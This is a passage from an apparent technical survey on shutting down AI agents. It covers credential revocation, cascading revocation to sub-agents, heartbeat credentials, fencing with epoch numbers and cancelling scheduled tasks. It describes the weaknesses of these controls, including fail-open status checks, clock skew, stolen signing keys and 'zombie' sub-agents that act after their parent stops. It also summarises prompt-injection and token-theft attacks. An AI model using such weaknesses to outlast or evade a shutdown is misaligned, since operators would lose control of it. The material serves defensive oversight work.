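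Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about ten operations a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. That seems reasonable, but credentials with a use limit should also have an expiry time, because a slow agent might otherwise keep a 50-use credential for weeks.

### Keys that several programs share

Revoking a shared key cuts off every program that uses it. Many shared keys also have no expiry date, so *T* in the formula has no limit and the keys work until somebody revokes them.

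Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for the security company VotalAI, say that agents commonly pass one broad credential unchanged to their sub-agents and tools. They ran LangGraph and inspected the code of two other agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none includes revocation by default, so developers have to add it themselves. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, partly provide it. The frameworks do not claim to manage authorization, and VotalAI sells a product that fills this gap.

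Suppose the invoice company's accounting software uses the same bank key as the nightly script. If the company revokes the key at 10:06, the script can't pay anything at 02:00, but the accountants can't pay anything that afternoon either. The company could avoid this interruption by giving the accounting software a new key and testing it before revoking the old one, but the old key would keep working until then. The script won't run for about sixteen hours, so the company has time to do this unless the agent itself can also use the key.

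If each agent and each scheduled job has its own key, an operator can revoke one key without cutting off the other programs. Where a bank issues only one key per customer, the company can keep that key in an intermediary and give each program its own token for the intermediary. An operator can then block one program without replacing the bank's key. If the agent or its script has a direct copy of the bank's key, blocking its token won't stop it, and the company has to replace the key.

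### When the status service is down

A service that can't check whether a token is still valid must either accept the request (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed).

Failing open keeps legitimate work going, but it removes the limit on the time between checks, so the agent can use a revoked token until it expires. An attacker with a stolen token would also have a reason to overload the status service, since that would keep the token working.

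Failing closed, as SoundGate does, prevents this, but an outage at one authorization server then halts every agent and program that depends on it. Singla's Agent Identity Protocol requires services to fail closed for sensitive operations.

When revocations are pushed to a service, a broken connection is a less visible failure because it looks the same as a period with no revocations. Regular test messages would reveal the difference, and the service could return to checking each token's status when the messages stop.

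A use limit still holds during an outage. As Parakhin points out, an agent cut off from the authority can perform its remaining operations but can't obtain more. Similarly, an agent with a lease can use the remaining minutes but can't get more.

The right choice depends on what a late request could do. The invoice company's bank should refuse payments if it can't check the token, because a delayed payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one. The service that stores suppliers' bills could let the agent keep reading them for a few minutes, but it should be stricter about changes to suppliers' bank details.

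## Revoking authority passed on to sub-agents

Revoking an agent's own tokens may leave its sub-agents with working ones. The invoice agent started sub-agent S-1 at 09:58 and gave it token T-82. If the company revokes only the agent's own tokens, T-81 and R-12, S-1 may be able to keep working. An operator with a complete log can also revoke T-82, but S-1 may have started agents of its own, and some of those may run at other companies.

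Cascading revocation is meant to solve this. It withdraws an agent's authority along with any authority that other agents derived from it. How well it works depends partly on how the agent passed on its authority.

### Passing on less authority at each step

If an agent gives a sub-agent a copy of its own token, the sub-agent can do everything its parent can. With OAuth Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth, the parent instead trades its token for a new one that records the chain of delegation and can carry fewer permissions. For example, S-1 might need to read one supplier's bills until 10:30 but never to make a payment.

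Some recent designs forbid a sub-agent to receive more authority than its parent has. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) requires the sub-agent's services, actions and expiry time to fall within its parent's. Yakung (2026) proposes a similar rule in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, an Internet-Draft that expired in September. Each ACAP credential also records how many times agents have passed the authority on, and contains a hash of the human instruction that began the task.

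An agent is easier to stop when its sub-agents' tokens can't outlast its own. Without this limit, a 60-minute token issued to S-1 at 09:58 would last until 10:58, eight minutes longer than the invoice agent's own access token. With the limit, both expire by 10:50, provided the company has revoked the refresh token.

Narrowing a sub-agent's credential also limits the damage it can do before anybody intervenes. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 random cases in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with its parent's broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed one. The gap is so large partly because the researchers assigned very small tasks. But a larger environment would increase only the first number, because the narrowed credential covers nothing beyond the task.

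### What frameworks and standards leave out

In their gap analysis, Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, for example through instructions hidden in a document. They ask whether the attacker can exceed the authority the agent was given. They consider four attacks: tricking an agent into misusing a permission it legitimately has, reusing a stolen token, gaining extra permissions, and taking over a sub-agent that has more authority than its task needs. All four succeeded against a simple system the researchers built to imitate common practice.

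They concluded that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen don't prevent any of the four by default. The Model Context Protocol does slightly better because it restricts each token to one server, which makes a stolen token less useful. The LangGraph test used a scripted agent instead of a model, and the result for the protocol comes from reading its specification.

The researchers also list eight properties that a safe system needs, including authority that narrows at each step, authority that services can trace to a person, and revocation that spreads promptly. The three frameworks provide none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol provides short-lived tokens and parts of several other properties, but it does not narrow authority from one agent to the next. The paper is inconsistent about whether the protocol supports revocation, with one table listing partial support and another listing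 none.

None of the nine existing standards analyzed has all eight properties. Token Exchange records the chain of delegation but does not support revocation. Macaroons are tokens that let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. They narrow authority well but do not support automatic key replacement.

Dantuluri and Sundi combined such parts in a broker of about 160 lines that must approve every tool call. It issues a narrower token at each step and refuses any token whose parent is revoked. The broker blocked all four attacks, but the researchers have not yet connected it to the frameworks or tested it with a live model. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, also combines existing OAuth standards and includes real-time cascading revocation.

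### When the parent stops but its sub-agents continue

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software. Partway through, the agent begins to produce insecure changes, and the operator shuts it down. The sub-agents still hold tokens that are valid for an hour, so they keep changing and releasing code. Deochake calls them zombie agents. *Stop Means Stop* traces the problem back about forty years, to programs that ended while work they had started on another computer was still running.

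Deochake reproduced the problem with five sub-agents that used GPT-4o-mini. In the 45 seconds after Deochake killed their parent agent, the sub-agents made another 175 tool calls, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour.

One remedy is to tell every descendant to stop. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that can end a sub-agent's process, for example if the sub-agent keeps repeating the same error. Tasks waiting for the sub-agent's result can then go ahead without it. This works well while the coordinator is running and controls the machine that the sub-agent runs on.

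Agents running elsewhere are harder to reach. Zhan and colleagues note that the A2A protocol has no single command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. The protocol also doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. Parakhin points out that a single offline agent can hold up the whole revocation if the system waits for every agent to confirm that it has lost its authority. If the system doesn't wait, the offline agent may keep its authority.

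The alternative is to make every sub-agent's authority depend on its parent's, so that when the parent loses authority, the sub-agent does too. Nobody then has to find the sub-agents or get a message to them. But a technical fault can also cut off healthy sub-agents. A company can use both methods, sending a message so that reachable sub-agents can finish in an orderly way and relying on the dependency to cut off the rest.

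### Heartbeat credentials

Deochake's design makes a sub-agent's authority depend on regular proof that its parent is still running. The proof is a short signed message called a heartbeat. With the recommended settings, the design works like this:

1. The parent creates a key for the sub-agent and issues a credential that links the sub-agent to this parent. Each service stores the public key that it needs to check the parent's heartbeats.
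2. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current 10-second period and sends it to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent contacts a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with its latest heartbeat and sends the result back.
4. The service checks both signatures and the link between sub-agent and parent. It refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three periods old.
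5. If the parent stops, no new heartbeats arrive. The last one soon becomes too old, and the services refuse the sub-agent.

A service needs only the stored key and its own clock, so it can enforce the limit even when it has lost contact with the authorization server. A sub-agent can outlive its parent by at most:

*W ≤ A + h + ε*

Here *A* is the maximum age at which a service accepts a heartbeat, *h* is the time between heartbeats, and *ε* is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. If *A* is 30 seconds, *h* is 10 seconds and *ε* is 1 second, the limit is 41 seconds.

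The extra interval *h* is needed because services count whole periods. A heartbeat signed at 10:06:00 belongs to the period that ends at 10:06:10, and services accept it for three more periods, until 10:06:40. A service whose clock is one second slow accepts it until 10:06:41. If the invoice company used this design and stopped the agent's program at 10:06:00, S-1 would lose access by 10:06:41.

Shutting off the model endpoint would not have the same effect, because the agent program sends the heartbeats and keeps running. A faulty parent also keeps its sub-agents authorised until somebody notices the fault and stops the parent. The time taken to notice is added to the 41 seconds.

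When Deochake repeated the test with five sub-agents, they made 48 tool calls in the 12 seconds after the parent agent terminated, and none after that. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. Deochake also instructed one sub-agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. The sub-agent did so, but the system refused all ten of its later tool calls.

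Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, from an hour to 40 seconds. The comparison assumes that services under OAuth check only a token's expiry time. A service that checks each token's status at every request would refuse a revoked one almost immediately. Heartbeats are more useful when the service can't reach the authorization server, or when sub-agents' tokens go unrevoked because nobody knows which sub-agents exist.

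The limit also depends on accurate clocks and a secure signing key. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, a sub-agent may outlive its parent by 70 seconds. A fast clock makes the service refuse healthy sub-agents. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats until the services receive an order to stop trusting that key. Deochake therefore assumes that the key is in protected hardware, which prevents copying. However, a hijacked parent program may still be able to use the hardware to sign heartbeats until somebody stops the program.

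Deochake suggests giving tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats limit their use. But a service that has not added the heartbeat check would accept a sub-agent's token until it expires. Leaving a sub-agent out when sending heartbeats is meant to stop only that sub-agent, but all of a parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so another one could pass it on.

Lost messages are a smaller problem. In a simulation where 10 percent of heartbeats went missing, services wrongly refused only 0.15 percent of requests. But if the parent can't deliver any heartbeats for 40 seconds, all its healthy sub-agents lose access. The parent can hand out heartbeats for future periods before a planned disconnection, but its sub-agents can then keep their access for longer after it stops.

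### A sub-agent with two parents

A heartbeat credential has one parent, but the supplier-checking agent receives authority from both the invoice agent and the purchasing department. The supplier-checking agent should lose only the authority it received from the invoice agent. Suppose it also relies on a register agent, which looks up suppliers in public company registers.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegation as a graph. Each agent is a point, and each delegation is an arrow from the giver to the receiver. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken route leads to it from a trusted starting point, which here is the company. Revocation removes one arrow, and the agents that should lose authority are those that no longer have any route:

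*T = reach(G) \ reach(G − e)*

*G* is the graph, *e* is the removed arrow and *reach* is the set of agents with a route from the starting point. The backslash means "except those in". If the company withdraws the authority that it gave the invoice agent, the results are:

| Agent | Remaining route from the company | VERA's rule | Cutting off every descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | None | Loses authority | Loses authority |
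| Sub-agent S-1 | None | Loses authority | Loses authority |
| Supplier-checking agent | Through purchasing | Keeps authority | Loses authority |
| Register agent | Through purchasing and the supplier-checking agent | Keeps authority | Loses authority |

Cutting off every descendant would leave the purchasing department without supplier checks, even though nobody had withdrawn its permission to use them.

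The company has to work this out separately for each permission. If the supplier-checking agent could read invoices only because the invoice agent allowed it, that permission should end. The supplier-checking agent also must not finish the invoice agent's check, C-17, under the purchasing department's authority, so it needs a record of whose authority each task uses.

A search for descendants can also cut off too few agents. If S-1 had hired a translation agent at another company, a search of the invoice company's own records might end at S-1 and leave the translation agent authorised.

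Withdrawing two delegations at once can cause another mistake. Suppose the company distrusts the supplier-checking agent itself and withdraws both of its delegations. Software that considers them one at a time finds a route through the other each time, so it revokes nothing. The software has to remove both delegations before looking for routes. In Liu and colleagues' tests on random graphs, the one-at-a-time method missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of combinations.

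VERA lets a service check the result without asking a central authority. The organisation behind the parent signs each delegation and any later revocation. The organisation behind the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations that the agent has accepted, so nobody can make an authorised agent look cut off by leaving one out. Checking the signatures for a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second. A service has to check them when it receives a revocation, but not at every tool call.

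To test the rule, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and then withdrew delegations one at a time. In 320 cases, the agent that had received the withdrawn delegation had another parent. VERA preserved that agent's authority in all 320 cases, while cutting off every descendant preserved it in none. A search confined to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where revocation should have crossed into another.

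The result for the 320 cases follows from the definitions of the two rules, so it mainly confirms that the software applies them correctly. How often agents share a sub-agent is less certain. Agents shared one in 13 of the 25 combinations, but the researchers designed those combinations themselves. They also extracted 47 graphs from public LangGraph applications and found a step with more than one parent in 31 of them. These graphs show the order of steps in a program, which may differ from how authority passes between agents.

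VERA's rule assumes that one remaining route is enough to keep a permission. That would be wrong for a payment that needs approval from two departments, because the permission should end as soon as either withdraws. The rule is also wrong for a compromised agent. If the malicious instruction in a supplier's bill had spread to the supplier-checking agent, the company should stop that agent even though the purchasing department still needs it.

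Liu and colleagues also do not specify how a revocation reaches the services, and a service that has not received it will keep accepting the agent. Heartbeats could help. The supplier-checking agent could hold one heartbeat credential from the invoice agent and another from the purchasing department's system, so only the first would lapse when the invoice agent stopped.

### Copies, replacements and restored versions

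Some agents can change their own code, start modified copies or return to an earlier version. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how this can multiply authority. If an agent that may spend 100 units makes two copies and each inherits its limit, the copies can spend 200 between them. They may also combine permissions that are safe only when separate. For example, one copy might be able to read confidential data and the other to send messages outside the company.

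Zhu and Wang propose a ledger outside the agents' control and a checkpoint that reads it before every protected action. Each new version of an agent gets a new number, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's. When an agent splits into copies, the original loses its authority and the copies share what remains of its budget. If the original had used 25 of its 100 units, the copies get at most 75 between them.

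The ledger activates a new version and disables the old one in a single step. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions able to make payments.

Revoking a version also revokes every version descended from it. The ledger records each version's ancestors, and the checkpoint blocks any version with a revoked ancestor. The company doesn't have to find every copy, because the checkpoint blocks each one when it next tries to act, even if it was offline during the revocation.

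Restoring an agent from a backup must not restore authority that has since been revoked. Suppose the invoice company backs up its agent at 10:00, including the refresh token and a record that the agent may make payments. The company revokes this authority at 10:06, and a technician restores the backup at 11:00. If services relied on the permission record in the backup, restoring it would undo the revocation. Restoring the backup could also let the agent spend the same budget twice.

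The company may still have a good reason to restore an older version, such as a harmful change in the newer one. Zhu and Wang let it reuse the old code but treat the result as a new version, which needs fresh approval from someone the agent doesn't control. Anything earlier versions spent still counts as spent. If the company has revoked an ancestor, it must issue a new grant, and can do so only when no other version is active.

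Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse, and it decided all of them correctly. A rule that checked each new version separately got 29 right, and one that only cascaded revocations got 23 right. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and simplified the competing rules themselves, so the scores illustrate the kinds of cases each rule can get wrong but do not predict how often it would fail in use. They also crashed the prototype at 16 points during a replacement, and exactly one version was active after every restart.

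The design allows each version only one parent, so it could not represent the supplier-checking agent's two sources of authority. The prototype also does not verify who sends it commands, which a real deployment would have to do. Like SoundGate, the ledger controls only actions that pass through its checkpoint.

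## Scheduled jobs and actions already in flight

Some of an agent's actions may still take effect after an operator has revoked its credentials and those of all its sub-agents. A bank that checked the agent's authority when it accepted a payment may not check again before it moves the money. A mail server can deliver queued messages without a token. A timer may start a program under a different account, whose credentials the operator had no reason to revoke.

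*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an action already in flight can mislead an operator. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees that its program has exited. Each step succeeds. But the message is still in the queue, so a worker program on another computer picks it up and completes the reservation.

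### What an operator can do about each action

The options depend on how far the action has got. At 10:06, the invoice agent had actions at every stage:

| Stage | Invoice agent's actions | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | The payments that the nightly script will request at 02:00 | Delete or block them without anyone else's help |
| Accepted but not completed | Payment P-204 at the bank, forty emails at the mail server | Ask whoever runs the service to cancel them, and wait for the outcome |
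| Completed | Two approved invoices, one supplier's new bank details | Reverse or offset them |

If the agent program has sent a request but received no reply, the request could be at any of these stages, or even still travelling. Kleppmann (2016) cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. With that delay, a payment request sent at 10:05:59 would reach the bank after 10:07. If the operator asked the bank about it at 10:06:30, the bank would truthfully answer that it had no such request. So the operator needs the bank to refuse the request when it arrives.

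### Orphaned calls

Work could outlive the program that started it long before there were AI agents. Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Procedure Call* (1981), is about programs that run procedures on other computers as if they were local. If the calling computer crashes, the procedure may keep running on the other one. Nelson called such a procedure an orphan, along with all the further calls it had made. The danger was that the calling computer would restart and repeat its calls while the orphans were still running.

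Suppose that computer A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D to do part of the work. If B crashes, the calls running on C and D are orphans. Nelson's main remedy, called extermination, works as follows:

1. Before B calls another computer for the first time, it writes that computer's name to storage that survives a crash. Each computer also records which others have called it.
2. When B restarts, it tells every computer that it had called to kill the work it was doing for B.
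3. C kills its orphan and tells D to kill the one that C had started there. Unrelated work on both computers continues.
4. B tells the computers that had called it, here A, that it crashed.

This adds almost no overhead in normal use, but it may never finish. If C is down too, B can't reach D's orphan, because only C had a record of that call. A broken network connection has the same effect. An operator faces the same difficulty when a sub-agent has delegated work to another agent and then gone offline.

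Nelson proposed two ways around this. One is to give every remote call a time limit, which any calls it makes inherit. Each computer then kills overdue calls without waiting for a message. The restarted computer has to wait at most *2E + s*, where *E* is the time limit and *s* is the largest difference between the computers' clocks. *E* is doubled because each computer checks for overdue calls only once per interval *E*. Leases and heartbeat credentials rely on the same principle, and in each case a short limit also ends healthy work.

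The other way uses numbered epochs and needs no clocks. When extermination fails, the restarted computer starts a new epoch with a higher number, and every call it makes carries that number. A computer that receives a call from a later epoch than its own aborts everything it is doing for other computers and adopts the new number. From then on, it rejects calls from earlier epochs and replies that a new one has begun. This eventually kills every orphan, but it also kills a lot of healthy work, and an orphan can keep running until the new number reaches its computer.

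Nelson had not implemented any of these orphan algorithms, but more recent designs for stopping agents also refuse requests with an old number.

### Detecting that the work has ended

An operator also needs to know when all the work is over. Checking that each computer is idle isn't enough, because a message may be on its way between two idle computers and start new work when it arrives. *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1980) solved this problem for work that starts with a single message and spreads from there.

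In their method, every message must eventually receive one signal in return. Each computer keeps two counts. *C* is the number of messages it has received and not yet answered with a signal, and *D* is the number it has sent that are still unanswered. It also remembers who sent the message that first set it to work, because that sender must get its last signal. A computer may send a signal only if:

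*C > 1, or C = 1 and D = 0*

A computer can answer most of its messages at any time, but it must hold back the last answer until it has finished its own work and received an answer to every message it sent.

Suppose the invoice agent asks the supplier-checking agent to check a supplier, and the supplier-checking agent asks the register agent to look up the supplier. The supplier-checking agent may finish its own part first, but it can't send its last signal until the register agent has answered. The invoice agent waits for that signal before it tells the company that everything is over.

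Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the final signal always comes once the work has ended, and never before. At any moment, the computers still involved form a tree that leads back to the starting point. A computer can drop out only when it has no branches below it, so the one that received the original message drops out last.

The method signals when work has ended but doesn't stop it. It also assumes that each computer sends a finite number of messages, but a job that repeats every night has no such limit. If a computer crashes and loses its counts, the final signal may never arrive.

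Even a correct signal would not show that an agent can no longer act. At 11:00, every program at the invoice company might be idle while the nightly script is still scheduled to run at 02:00. Zhu and Wang point out that the reverse can also happen. The supplier-checking agent may be busy with the purchasing department's work long after everything under the invoice agent's authority has ended.

### Refusing requests that carry an old number

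Kleppmann explains how a service can recognise a request that arrives too late. The example concerns a lock, which is meant to let only one program at a time change a file:

1. Program 1 obtains the lock, which expires after a set time, and receives the number 33. It then pauses unexpectedly.
2. The lock expires. Program 2 obtains it, receives the number 34 and writes to the file.
3. Program 1 resumes, unaware that its lock has expired, and sends its own change with the number 33.
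4. The storage service has already processed a request numbered 34, so it refuses the one numbered 33.

Program 1 could not have prevented the problem by checking its lock just before writing, because it might pause between the check and the write, or the network might delay its request. The service that receives the request has to do the checking.

The same idea works for stopping an agent if every request carries the number of the authority it was made under. Suppose the invoice agent works under authority number 7. At 10:06 the company retires that number, and the bank begins to refuse it. The payment request that was in transit when the operator asked about it reaches the bank at 10:07 with number 7, and the bank refuses it. The refusal doesn't depend on anyone's clock or on the agent's cooperation.

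In the lock example, the storage service treated 33 as out of date because Program 2 had sent it a request with a higher number. But when a company stops an agent for good, a successor may never send the bank a request numbered 8. The company therefore has to directly tell the bank, and every other service that might receive a late request, that 7 is no longer valid.

### Confirming that an authority has ended

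Zhu and Wang build a full protocol on this idea. It covers everything started under one original grant of authority, such as the company's permission for the invoice agent to handle bills. The grant has a number, which they call an epoch. Each service installs a fence, which is a lasting rule to refuse that number.

They define a retired number as quiescent once three conditions hold. Every service involved must have installed its fence and accepted nothing under the old number since. There must be a receipt for each action that was unfinished when the company retired the number, or that a service accepted after that but before installing its fence. Anything else that could still use the old authority, such as a task, a token or a timer, must have ended, lost its ability to cause effects or moved to another valid authority.

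This is weaker in one respect than quiescence as defined earlier, where nothing can still cause a new effect, because Zhu and Wang allow an action to finish if a service accepted it before its fence. Payment P-204 could therefore settle after the company had received a certificate of quiescence. Whether the forty emails go out depends on when the mail server checks the authority number. If it checks again before sending each message, the fence stops them. If it checks only when a message enters the queue, it sends all forty, and the certificate is still correct.

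The protocol has six steps:

1. **Retire the number.** A central ledger retires number 7 and saves a list of the services, the connections between them and the messages still unaccounted for. Nobody can now issue or enlarge a permission under 7, but existing requests may still succeed.
2. **Find what depends on it.** The ledger records which authority each task is actually using. A shared agent can continue a task only by switching it to another current authority, without widening what the task may do.
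3. **Install the fences.** Each service starts to refuse number 7 and writes receipts for the actions that it accepted earlier.
4. **Account for messages between services.** Each message has its own identifier and must end in one of three ways: the receiving service accepts it, refuses it or lets it expire.
5. **Collect signed reports.** Each service reports its fence, its receipts and anything still open.
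6. **Combine the reports.** A separate program checks them against the saved list and gives a verdict.

In step 2, the ledger records which combinations of authorities are sufficient, so unlike VERA's rule, it can handle a payment that needs approval from two departments.

Step 4 is necessary because two accurate reports can be misleading together. One service sends a message and reports that it has nothing left to do, and the other reports the same because the message hasn't arrived yet. The protocol compares exact identifiers instead of totals, so a lost message can't cancel out a duplicated one.

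A receipt is valid only if the entries in the service's own log are in this order:

*acceptance < fence < receipt*

The bank accepted P-204 at 10:04:58, so it can write a receipt for P-204 after the fence is in place. The rule compares positions in a single log, so the bank's clock and the company's don't have to agree.

The requirements differ between kinds of service:

| Where authority can survive | What the service must refuse and record | What prevents a positive verdict |
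|---|---|---|
| Token issuer | Refuse the old number and account for every token derived from it | Unknown derived tokens, or services that rely on saved answers |
| Queue, scheduled job or automatic trigger | Refuse new messages under the old number, keep a log without gaps and record how each accepted message ended | A forgotten schedule, or a program that takes messages from the queue without checking the number |
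| Reservation or payment service | Check the number when a reservation becomes final, and record the outcome | Doubt about whether the action became final |
| Another company's agent | Show that the task has ended and list any work it passed on | A reply that only acknowledges the cancellation |

### The three verdicts and what they depend on

The verdict is *quiescent* only if all the evidence is present and consistent. It is *not quiescent* if something is provably still live, such as an open task or a message with no recorded ending. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the verdict is *indeterminate*. Waiting longer doesn't make up for missing evidence, so if the mail provider hasn't replied after a week, the operator still can't claim that the emails have stopped.

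Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate is never wrong, provided that nine assumptions hold. The most demanding is that the saved list is complete, meaning that every route by which the old authority could cause an effect passes through a listed service that has a fence. The nightly script would break this assumption if the bank accepted its key, K-3, without requiring an authority number. The other assumptions include authentic reports and records that survive a crash. To show that the process finishes, Zhu and Wang need two further assumptions, roughly that services eventually respond and messages eventually arrive, because a service that stays unreachable can hold up the certificate forever.

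No protocol can confirm that an agent's authority has ended if a service reveals nothing about its pending requests and can't install a fence. Two situations can look identical from outside even though in one of them the service holds a delayed request that will succeed tomorrow. A checker sees the same evidence in both, so it must either risk wrongly reporting that the authority has ended or never report it, even when it has. A deployer who wants to be able to confirm a stop therefore has to choose, before the agent starts work, services that either reveal their pending requests or can install a fence.

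Zhu and Wang tested a prototype in 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the stop began. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the number without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the number and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
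| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Refused |
| The same, with a second program that had read the old records | 1 | Refused |

The timing of the action was the same in the first three rows, so the fence caused the difference in outcomes. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. Separately written checking software confirmed each result and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

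The prototype ran on local files and contacted no real bank, mail server or agent service. Its results support the logic of the protocol but don't show that a company could use it today. Existing standards for tokens and agent tasks each provide only part of the evidence the protocol requires. With today's services, many operators would probably get an indeterminate verdict, at least for a while.

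### Scheduled jobs

A scheduled job is easy to miss because it may show no activity between runs. How to stop it depends on what it needs to run and who controls the schedule.

Some scheduled jobs call a model each time they run. If the operator shuts off every model such a job can reach, its runs will fail only until somebody restores access, so the operator also has to delete the schedule.

A job that doesn't call the model, like the nightly script, needs only a working computer and a credential. The operator should both delete the schedule and revoke the credential. Deleting the schedule alone does not stop a run that has already begun or a second copy on another machine. Revoking the bank key alone stops the payments, but the script will still run and may do other things, such as send emails.

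The agent may also have scheduled a job on a system that the deployer doesn't run. For example, the invoice agent could have set up a recurring payment at the bank instead of writing a script. The company would then have nothing to delete on its own computers, and revoking the agent's token might not stop the payments, because the bank makes them without receiving a new request. The company would have to ask the bank to cancel the recurring payment. It could reduce this risk in advance by not letting the agent create recurring payments, or by allowing only those with an end date.

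### How Claude Code stores and cancels scheduled tasks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers three kinds of scheduled task. All call the model, but they run in different places and end in different ways.

| | Session task | Desktop task | Cloud task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In an open session on the user's computer | In a new session on the user's computer | On Anthropic's servers, or in the organisation's own environment |
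| If the computer is off | It does not run | It does not run, but may catch up later | It runs as usual |
| How to cancel it | Ask Claude to cancel it, which it does by the task's ID | Pause or delete it on its page in the app | Pause or delete it on its page on the web |

According to Anthropic's documentation, session tasks in Claude Code stop when the session exits. If the user resumes the session, Claude Code restores most tasks that have not expired. Recurring tasks expire after seven days, but run one final time first. A setting turns off the scheduler, including for existing tasks.

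Ctrl-C usually interrupts a program, but pressing it twice in a background session disconnects the user without stopping a loop that is waiting for its next round. To stop the loop, the user has to press Esc before disconnecting.

Switching off the computer only postpones a scheduled desktop task. Anthropic says that when the app restarts, it checks whether the task missed any runs in the past seven days and, if so, starts one catch-up run. A harmful daily task may therefore run soon after the user turns the laptop back on.

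Cloud tasks are the least likely to be stopped by accident. According to Anthropic, they act through the user's linked accounts, so their code changes and messages appear under the user's name. They can start on a schedule, after an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, or when other software that holds the task's token requests it. Deleting that token takes effect immediately but leaves the task's other triggers in place. In a company, an account owner can turn off cloud tasks for everyone, which stops existing tasks and prevents new ones.

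A cloud task that loses access to GitHub skips its runs, but it resumes by itself if the user reconnects within 72 hours. After 72 hours, it turns off until somebody turns it back on. If a company disconnects GitHub on Monday because of a faulty task and reconnects it on Wednesday, after repairing the damage, the task will start again unless somebody has also paused or deleted it.

These controls cover only tasks that Claude Code's own schedulers manage. If an agent installs a script in the operating system's scheduler, as the invoice agent did, the operator has to look for it there.

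### When the invoice company can say that its agent has stopped

Suppose that by 10:07 the operator has ended the agent's program and its sub-agent, withdrawn the supplier check and ordered all their tokens revoked. The operator still has to deal with the payment, the emails and the script separately.

The operator asks the bank to cancel payment P-204, quoting the bank's reference number. The bank replies that it has received the request, but the payment may still go through. The operator has to wait until the bank reports that it has cancelled the payment or that the payment has settled.

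The company runs its own mail server, so an administrator can pause the queue. Nine of the 40 emails have already gone out, and the administrator deletes the other 31. The server's log records the outcome of each message, so the company knows which suppliers to contact.

The script has not started its nightly run, so the operator can delete job J-1 and the script. The company also gives the accounting software its own bank key and then revokes K-3. If the bank's log shows a refused attempt to use K-3 at 02:00, there is another copy of the script somewhere.

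What the operator can truthfully report changes during the day:

| Time | What the operator has confirmed | What the operator can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| 10:07 | The program and the sub-agent have ended | The agent is making no more decisions, but some of its work may continue |
| 11:30 | Every service refuses the old tokens and K-3, the script is gone and the email queue holds none of the agent's messages | The agent can start nothing new, but one payment is pending |
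| 15:40 | The bank reports the final outcome of P-204 | The agent has stopped |

The last statement is true whether the bank cancelled or completed the payment, but the company gets its money back automatically only if the bank cancelled it. If the company isn't sure that its activity log recorded every job and request, the operator should say that the agent has stopped as far as the company's records show.

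## Leaving a safe state and undoing what was done

An agent that has stopped completely may still leave damage behind, and the stop itself can cause some of it. If somebody kills an agent's program while it is moving customer records from an old database table to a new one, each table may hold half of the customers, and any software that reads only one table misses the rest. If a trading agent buys shares but halts before selling a contract to protect against a price fall, its owner is left exposed to that fall. If a hospital agent cancels a patient's old prescription and enters a new one, but halts before asking a doctor to confirm it, the patient may get neither drug.

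### Immediate and controlled stops

Engineers faced this problem with machinery long ago. As Perez explains, IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power. An abrupt stop can injure escalator riders, so for ordinary stops a "glide stop" slows the steps gradually. In a chemical plant, a sudden shutdown can release heat and pressure that the running process had kept under control.

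For an agent, an immediate stop means killing the program and revoking every credential at once. A controlled stop could work like this:

1. The agent program accepts no new work and discards any tool calls that it has not started.
2. Recovery software finishes or undoes each piece of work that is half done, within a fixed time limit.
3. The operator ends the program and revokes the credentials, even if the second step has failed.

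The recovery software should not rely on the agent's model, which may be the source of the trouble. It also needs its own narrow credential. If the operator revokes all access first, the software may not have permission to remove the half-copied customer records.

An immediate stop is better when an attacker controls the agent, because every extra second helps the attacker. A controlled stop is better when a half-finished job would do more harm than a few more seconds of work. The deployer should decide which stop to use for each task before the agent starts, since an operator in an emergency may not know what the agent is in the middle of.

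### What counts as a safe state

The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it "to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that neither the Act nor any of the other laws, standards and company policies in a survey of forty defines a safe state.

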